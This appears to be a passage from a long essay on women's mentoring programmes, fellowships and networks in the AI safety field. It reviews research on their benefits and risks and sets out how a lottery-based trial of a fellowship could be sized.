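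The economists had a clear career path, in which a senior professor knows roughly how many papers a junior colleague needs for tenure and how long she has to write them. AI safety has no equivalent of tenure, and advice on which research to pursue can be out of date within a year. Many newcomers also depend on short grants, and a two-day workshop can't keep a woman in the field if her funding runs out. But a well-timed introduction could make more difference when a career is uncertain.

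The student experiments carry over less well. The engineering students were mostly in their first year at university, when confidence may change more easily than it does after a decade of work. At Essex, the students who benefited were those at risk of failing, whereas fellowships such as Athena admit people who have already done well. Those results are more relevant to introductory courses, which people of any ability can join and many may not finish.

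None of these studies seems to report separate results for trans or non-binary people. A trans woman might benefit as much as other women from an introduction to an employer, but any gain in confidence from an all-women class would depend on how people in the class treated her.

### A lottery for an AI safety fellowship

A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could run its own trial at little cost. Staff would first reject anyone who isn't ready, then draw lots among the rest. The size of the trial would depend on how big an effect they want to detect, for example 70% of fellows still working in AI safety two years later, compared with 50% of those who weren't drawn.

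The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of losers who stay and p₂ the share of winners. The figure 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the fellowship has no effect, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7:

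n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

The trial therefore needs about 90 winners and 90 losers. With 13 in each group, the size of Athena's first round, it would produce a convincing result less than one time in five if the fellowship really raised retention from 50% to 70%. If 10 of the 13 winners and only 5 of the 13 losers stayed, the evidence would still be borderline.

| Losers who stay | Winners who stay | People needed in each group | Rounds of 13 fellows |
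|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 30 |
| 50% | 65% | 167 | 13 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 | 7 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 | 3 |

A rise of 20 percentage points is optimistic, since mentoring raised technology employment by 15 points in Poland and CeMENT raised academic employment by 11. A fellowship that ran one round a year would need 13 years to detect a 15-point effect. By then AI safety would have changed so much that the answer would be of little use.

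Several programmes could get an answer sooner by pooling their rounds. They would need similar entry requirements and the same definition of staying in the field. They would also have to compare winners only with losers from the same round, because jobs may be easier to find in some years than in others. Magnify Mentoring has about 200 mentees a year and could reach 90 in each group in one year, if it has enough suitable applicants to turn some away. But its mentoring is lighter than a fellowship and covers many careers besides AI safety, so its effect would probably be smaller.

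Following more losers than winners also helps, since losers cost almost nothing. With two losers for every winner, about 66 fellows are enough to detect the rise from 50% to 70%. At 13 fellows per round, that takes about five rounds instead of seven, as long as each round has 39 qualified applicants.

Losers who get in later shrink the measured gap between the groups. In the CeMENT trial, about 17% of the losers eventually attended. If that happened here and those women benefited fully, the gap would fall from 20 points to less than 17, and the trial would need about 130 people in each group. Banning losers from reapplying would avoid this, but it would be unfair to them. It is better to let them reapply, count them in their original group and plan for a larger trial.

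Mentors may object to leaving the choice to luck. The Polish method gives them most of what they want, because each mentor names two applicants she would be happy to work with and the lottery decides between them. Of 160 mentors, 151 agreed to this. The other nine didn't want to spend time choosing someone they might not get. A fellowship could also guarantee places to two or three exceptional applicants and leave them out of the comparison.

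Organisers should explain the lottery before anyone applies. CeMENT told both winners and losers that it had chosen at random from the eligible applicants. This is kinder than an ordinary rejection, because a woman who loses knows she was good enough. She may also be more willing to answer follow-up questions two years later.

### What to record

The organisers should choose one main outcome before the first draw, such as paid work or a funded research place in AI safety two years later. Other measures can help to explain the main result:

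- Before the draw: work experience, children, location, previous contacts in the field, and whether the applicant would also join a mixed programme.
- After six months: applications, interviews, offers, finished projects, and senior people who would give a reference.
- After one, two and three years: employer, type of work, hours, and whether the work is in AI safety, elsewhere in AI or in another field.
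- When someone leaves: her reasons, including money, family, harassment and loss of interest.

The main outcome should come from public profiles where possible, because happy participants are more likely to answer surveys. In Poland, the people who classified the jobs didn't know who had won the lottery. Ginther and colleagues couldn't find a current job for seven women and assumed they had left the academic career path. This is reasonable if the same rule applies to both groups.

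The analysis should also count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to. Four of the Polish winners found technology jobs before the programme started and gave up their places to women who had lost. Athey and Palikot left the four out of their main analysis and found that this made little difference. In a small trial, leaving out such winners could matter a lot, because some losers will find jobs just as early and still be counted.

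A lottery that gives some applicants a fellowship and others nothing can't show whether the fellowship needs to be for women only. To test that, a lottery would have to assign women to a women-only or a mixed version, and applicants would have to agree to accept either. If 70% of women stayed in the field after the women-only version and 60% after the mixed one, the trial would need about 350 women in each version to detect the difference, which is more than the field's fellowships could supply.

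Introductory courses could test this much sooner. BlueDot Impact already teaches large numbers of people in small groups. It could randomly assign women who are happy with either option to an all-women or a mixed group, then compare how many finish the course and how many later apply for something else. It would need about 290 women in each kind of group to detect a rise in completion from 70% to 80%, and somewhat more because members of the same group influence one another. Men would still have places on the course, and the extra work would mostly be scheduling.

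## What can go wrong with such groups?

Members of a women's group may make good friends there but get no job leads. The group can also give colleagues a reason to doubt members' ability, and take up the time of the few women who could run it. Researchers have studied these risks in companies, universities and laboratories, but apparently never in AI safety. There is less evidence for other risks, such as an employer sponsoring a women's dinner instead of fixing its complaints process. Organisers can design groups in ways that reduce most of the risks, but hardly anyone has tested these designs.

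### Friends but no job leads

*Homophily and Differential Returns* (Ibarra, 1992) studied who talked to whom in an advertising firm. Women went to other women for friendship and support, but to men for access to what helped them at work. Men were more likely than women to have ties of every kind with their own sex. Women were about as well connected as comparable men, but men seemed to gain more from similar positions and qualifications.

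If AI safety works the same way, a woman who spends her one free evening a month with other women may come home encouraged but not meet anyone who is hiring. This is a concern because most senior people in the field are men. But Ibarra studied a single firm more than 30 years ago, and a later paper, *The influence of gender ratios on academic careers*, calls the evidence on differences between men's and women's networks contradictory or inconclusive. It cites studies of bonus payments and of promotion among French academics in which the same kinds of network helped both sexes.

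*A network's gender composition and communication pattern predict women's leadership success* (Yang, Chawla and Uzzi, 2019) suggests that women benefit from having both a wide network and a close circle of women. The researchers analysed 4.55 million emails among 728 graduates of a leading American business school, 186 of them women, who all went straight into leadership jobs. Men and women who were well connected across the whole school got higher-ranked jobs. Of the most successful women, 77% also had strong ties to an inner circle of two or three women who were in close touch with one another.

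Women with many connections and a mostly female inner circle had an expected job rank 2.5 times that of women with few connections and a mostly male one. These groups differ in both number of connections and inner circle, so the gap can't all be attributed to the inner circle. Yang, Chawla and Uzzi also used the school's partly random assignment of students to classes to check whether inner circles caused better jobs. They found an effect for women and none for men, but in their main analysis they couldn't rule out that the pattern was the same for women and men.

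Successful women had close female contacts who knew different people outside their circle. Each of these contacts put the woman within reach of nearly twice as many new people as a less successful woman's close contact did. Four women who share an office in London probably all know the same 50 people, but four women from an AI company, a university, a government institute and a funder could introduce one another to many more. A women's group that wants to help its members find jobs should therefore recruit from many organisations.

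The largest experiment on separate groups also favours them. *With a Little Help from My (Girl) Friends* (Melin, Yang and Goulas, 2026) randomly assigned 2,749 unemployed women on an online career-training platform to all-women or mixed groups of about six. Members took their own courses and could write to one another on a group forum.

| Outcome | Mixed groups | All-women groups |
|---|---|---|
| Finished training on time | 67% | 76% |
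| Earned a professional certificate | 8% | 15% |
| Found a job in their field, among those with a certificate | 9% | 24% |

Adjusting for differences in the women's courses and backgrounds reduced the gaps to about 7, 5 and 12 percentage points. The figure for jobs is unreliable because only about 36 women in the mixed groups earned a certificate, and about three of them found a job in their field. Of all the women assigned to each kind of group, about 3.6% in all-women groups and 0.7% in mixed ones got both a certificate and such a job. All-women groups still did better, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

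This is much better evidence for all-women groups than the Essex experiment with seven classes, but it doesn't remove the worry about access to men, because most people on the platform were women and the men had few useful contacts or resources that the women lacked. Melin and colleagues expect a smaller benefit where members work towards a shared goal, and think mixed groups could do better if men had much stronger connections. Men in AI safety do have much stronger connections than women.

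The obvious remedy is to let senior men mentor in a women's programme. Athena recruited established researchers without requiring them to be women, and promised its fellows opportunities to network in the wider field. No trial seems to have compared women's fellowships that have mentors of both sexes with those that have only female mentors. Melin and colleagues instead suggest a mixed group that begins with some same-gender sessions, but they didn't test it.

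### Will others think less of her?

When a woman gets a place in a women's programme, her colleagues may suspect that she got in because of her gender, and she may come to suspect it herself. Psychologists call the colleagues' reaction discounting, which means that people give less weight to someone's ability when they see another possible reason for that person's success.

Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz, in *The Stigma of Affirmative Action*, combined 45 samples totalling 6,432 participants. Affirmative action here means any policy that gives an underrepresented group extra help in getting or doing a job. In a typical laboratory study, researchers told some participants that they had been chosen for a task because of their sex. In field studies, they asked employees to what extent their organisation had such a policy.

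| Outcome | Correlation with affirmative action |
|---|---|
| Others' rating of her competence | −0.27 |
| Others' rating of her warmth | −0.28 |
| Others' rating of her performance | −0.23 |
| Her rating of her own competence | −0.22 |
| Her rating of her own performance | −0.32 |
| Her measured performance | −0.19 |

These effects are moderate. If half the people in a study had benefited from such a policy, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that the average beneficiary's competence rating was lower than those of about 71% of the others. The results were similar in the laboratory and in the field, and for policies with strong and weak preferences. Men and white people also rated themselves as less competent when a policy favoured them.

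Mentoring differs from most of the policies in these studies. Under a strong hiring preference, a woman who meets the minimum standard may get the job ahead of a better-qualified man. A weak preference helps her only when she ties with another candidate. Mentoring and targeted recruitment help her before the hiring decision, and she then competes with everyone else. This kind of help might carry less stigma, but Leslie and colleagues, who call it "opportunity enhancement", found too few studies of it to estimate an effect.

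A selective women's fellowship falls somewhere in between. It prefers women when filling its places, so an employer may give the fellowship less weight on a CV, but has no such reason to discount a good paper a fellow wrote there. The fellow herself can remember that every other applicant had to meet the same gender rule, so her gender can't explain why she was chosen over them.

Belonging to a women's network may also affect a woman's reputation. *Gender Homophily in Workplace Networks* (Kang, 2025) found that women in a US retail bank gained more recognition as leaders if their networks were mixed. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, men who read about a woman with mostly female contacts worried that she would favour women, and this made them see her as less of a leader. People also overestimated the share of women in their female colleagues' networks, so a woman who goes to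 one women's dinner a month may seem to spend much more time with women than she does.

Publicising people's qualifications is the best-supported way to reduce doubts about their competence, though apparently none of the supporting experiments took place in an AI safety fellowship. *How companies can minimize the stigma of affirmative action* (2014) also advises employers to make clear that a programme involves no preferences, but a women-only fellowship can't honestly say that about its own places. It can still publish its entry standard, set the same technical test as a mixed programme and show employers each fellow's work.

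Good qualifications are unlikely to make resentful coworkers friendlier. Leslie and colleagues think people see a policy's beneficiaries as cold because they compete with them for jobs. Based on this theory, they suggest explaining how the policy helps everyone, but they didn't test the suggestion. The organizers of a women's fellowship could point out, if it is true, that it brings in mentors who would otherwise have supervised nobody.

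The researchers still did not think employers should drop such policies. David Mayer, one of the three, told Leonard in *Affirmative Action Policies Can Perpetuate Stigmas* that affirmative action and equal employment policies had done "much more good than harm". Applicants to an AI safety fellowship have to weigh some lost credibility against the project, reference and contacts they would gain. Joining may add little for a woman who already has offers from open programmes, but it is much less of a risk for one who has no other offer.

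### Who books the room?

Someone has to find speakers, book a room and answer emails, and in a women's group that person is usually a woman. If she is a researcher, she is judged mainly on her research, so this work may hold back her career.

Women already do more than their share of such work in universities. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues) examined responses to an email that asked 3,271 academics at a large public university to volunteer for faculty committees. Among the women, 7.0% agreed, compared with 2.6% of the men. Women were about a quarter of the academics but held 37.5% of the committee seats.

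To find out why, Babcock and colleagues put students into anonymous groups of three and gave them two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each person received $1. If somebody did, the volunteer received $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

The gap disappeared in single-sex groups. Men and women each volunteered about 2.7 times, and all-male groups found a volunteer as often as all-female ones. In mixed groups, both sexes apparently expect women to step forward, so men wait and women volunteer. A natural difference in generosity therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a third experiment, participants saw photographs of the group and chose someone to ask. In mixed groups, each woman had a 39% chance of being asked and each man 27%. Women were also more likely to say yes.

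A women's group has no men who will wait for a woman to volunteer, but it also leaves all the work to women. Suppose an office has 40 men and 10 women, and four men and one woman organise its general events. If two more women then run a women's network, 30% of the women and 10% of the men are organising something.

Mentoring can be an even heavier burden. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 12 male mentors for every woman. At that ratio, a pool of 156 senior researchers would include 12 women, and a scheme that needed 12 female mentors would have to recruit all of them.

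Organising a group does have some rewards. An organiser gets to know everyone who comes, which is valuable in a field that hires through contacts. A newcomer may gain more from running three evenings than from attending them, but a senior researcher who already has these contacts gains much less. BlueDot Impact reduces the work for graduates of its courses by handling invitations and reminders, and it can pay for snacks.

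Paying organisers is fairer than relying on favours, but a researcher who organises still loses hours she would have spent on a paper. Hiring someone whose career is in events would be better. Men can also book rooms and order food for a meeting they won't attend. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* recommends assigning such tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and recognising them in annual reviews. These ideas follow from the experiments, but the experiments didn't test them.

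### A dinner instead of a complaints process

A manager who wants to appear helpful has a reason to pay for a women's dinner rather than set up a good complaints process. The employer can hold the dinner this month and mention it in its next annual report, whereas the complaints process takes longer and may lead to the dismissal of a valued colleague.

Women's groups can also imply that women are the problem, and *Magic Will Happen if You Gather Us in One Room* (2025), by Hein, Diehl and Kreutzer, offers some evidence of this. The researchers followed women's networks in Germany and Britain for three years, observed 40 events and interviewed 75 participants and organisers. Diehl explains in *Women's networks* that some well-meant events taught women to adapt their behaviour, and even their clothes, to what male superiors expected. A confidence workshop in AI safety could imply the same if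 the real problem is a supervisor who keeps asking his students out.

The study doesn't show that employers with women's networks handle complaints worse than employers without them. CEA held popular meetups for women for years and still failed Frances Lorenz when she was harassed, but nothing suggests that the meetups caused the failure. Without them, CEA might have had the same complaints process and fewer places for women to find support.

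A group can also push for reform. Diehl found that networks worked best when women ran them and pursued a concrete goal together, such as more transparent appointments. Such projects also brought together women at different stages of their careers. In AI safety, a group could ask each employer that sponsors it to publish how many complaints it received and how long it took to handle them. In a very small organisation, even the number could identify someone, so several employers might have to publish a combined figure. Diehl's study is a good reason to try this, but it relied on observation and interviews and had no comparison group.

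### Private warnings

Women often warn one another about men they consider dangerous, and a women's group is an obvious place to do it. In the trial by Melin and colleagues, about 12% of posts in all-women groups discussed family roles and other parts of members' identities, compared with 6% in mixed groups. Nobody in a mixed group mentioned being divorced, widowed, pregnant or a single parent. Women who speak more freely about their own lives may also do so about a colleague.

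Private warnings are fast and don't require proof. A woman who hears that a researcher harassed his last two students can avoid meeting him alone that evening, while a formal investigation may take months. If the official process is slow or untrustworthy, a private warning may be her only protection.

But a warning about a man reaches only the women someone trusts with it. A student who arrived last week is probably the least likely to hear it, and may be the most likely to accept a stranger's offer of help. As regulars learn to avoid the man, he may spend more of his time with newcomers.

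Mistakes are also hard to correct. Suppose a woman tells three friends about an incident with a man, and each of them mentions it to the same colleague. The colleague may believe that he has harassed three people. He can't correct the error because he doesn't know about these conversations, and he may notice only that nobody wants to work with him any more.

Women can suffer from private accusations too, as Lorenz did when a colleague circulated a document about her behind her back.

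How much evidence a warning needs should depend on what people do with it. A woman can decline a drink with a man without first hearing his side, but before an organiser bans him from a conference or an employer drops him from a shortlist, they should find out what happened and let him respond.

A group can ask members to share only their own experiences and to keep them out of shared documents, where a mistake could last for years. It can also tell every newcomer who takes complaints, which protects newcomers without accusing anybody. A more ambitious scheme would have an outsider hold confidential reports. If two women named the same man, the outsider would put them in touch, provided both agreed. The outsider would need legal advice, and would have to act at once if a report suggested that someone was in immediate danger. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures in AI safety.

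### Which women?

A women's group can be as narrow in culture and personality as the field around it. When Athena announced its first round, a LessWrong commenter hoped that people from different cultures would apply and that the programme would avoid the "all women but oops it's all girlbosses" trap. A girlboss is a confident, ambitious career woman, and the commenter presumably worried that the programme would attract women who already fitted in.

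The same commenter wanted to apply but had almost used up the time they could spend in Britain that year, and Athena's help with travel costs couldn't change that. Groups also exclude women in Nairobi when they meet for dinner in Berkeley, and women without savings when their fellowships are unpaid.

Women who attend may want different things. In the German and British networks, women early in their careers came for friendship, support and fun. Those in mid-career wanted to meet senior women who could help them advance, while the senior women wanted to talk business with their equals. Diehl found that no real exchange took place when organisers put the senior women on a stage and everyone else in the audience. Compulsory attendance could also do harm when people's aims were very different.

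Groups that help women on average can help some women more than others. In the trial by Melin and colleagues, the effect on jobs was concentrated among women in suburbs. About two thirds of the women were white, and the main results don't show whether all-women groups helped white women and other women equally.

Limiting who an event is for can be useful. BlueDot advises its hosts to decide whether an evening is for women already in the field, curious newcomers or both, and considers "thoughtful, considered exclusion" vital to any gathering. An evening for women who manage research teams can discuss problems that students don't have yet. But organisers should choose such limits for a reason. If everyone at an evening meant to be open went to the same three universities, the organisers probably invited only their friends.

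Online meetings, payments and childcare would let more women take part. Melin and colleagues show that online groups can work, though they didn't compare them with in-person groups. No women's programme in AI safety seems to have published how the mix of class, race or nationality among its members changed after it offered money or moved online. A programme could find out by asking applicants a few optional questions about their backgrounds before and after such a change.

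### The men outside

Critics of separate groups argue that people should be judged as individuals. A man who knows nobody in AI safety doesn't benefit from most senior researchers being men. A women's group that turns him away treats him as a representative of his sex, which is what women object to when others do it to them. Critics can add that if researchers in the field claim to judge arguments on their merits, they shouldn't consider who is making them.

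Critics can also ask how a women's network that passes on job leads differs from an old boys' network. Its supporters want it to give women the trust and solidarity that men get from knowing other men. But if it is unfair for men to fill jobs through private friendships, it seems unfair for women to do so too.

Men can still go to nearly every other event, which partly answers the objection that these groups exclude them. In the online trial, men also did no better in groups with more men. This suggests that men in mixed groups lose little when women have groups of their own, although the trial had no all-male groups. But neither point applies when only members of a women's network hear about a job. A man without contacts then loses a chance at the job, and an employer who might have preferred him loses a candidate.

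Resentment can also hurt the women a group is meant to help, if colleagues see them as unfair competitors. A group could reduce this resentment by posting every job lead publicly and opening its talks to everyone, while keeping the social event afterwards for members only. Men would then get the same information, and women could still speak frankly about their colleagues. Men might fill the room at talks and ask most of the questions, so the host could take the first few from women.

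Nobody seems to have compared talks open to everyone with talks only for women and trans people. BlueDot could alternate the two for a year and count how many women come, ask a question and return. If fewer women returned after the open talks, organisers would have evidence that including men puts some women off.
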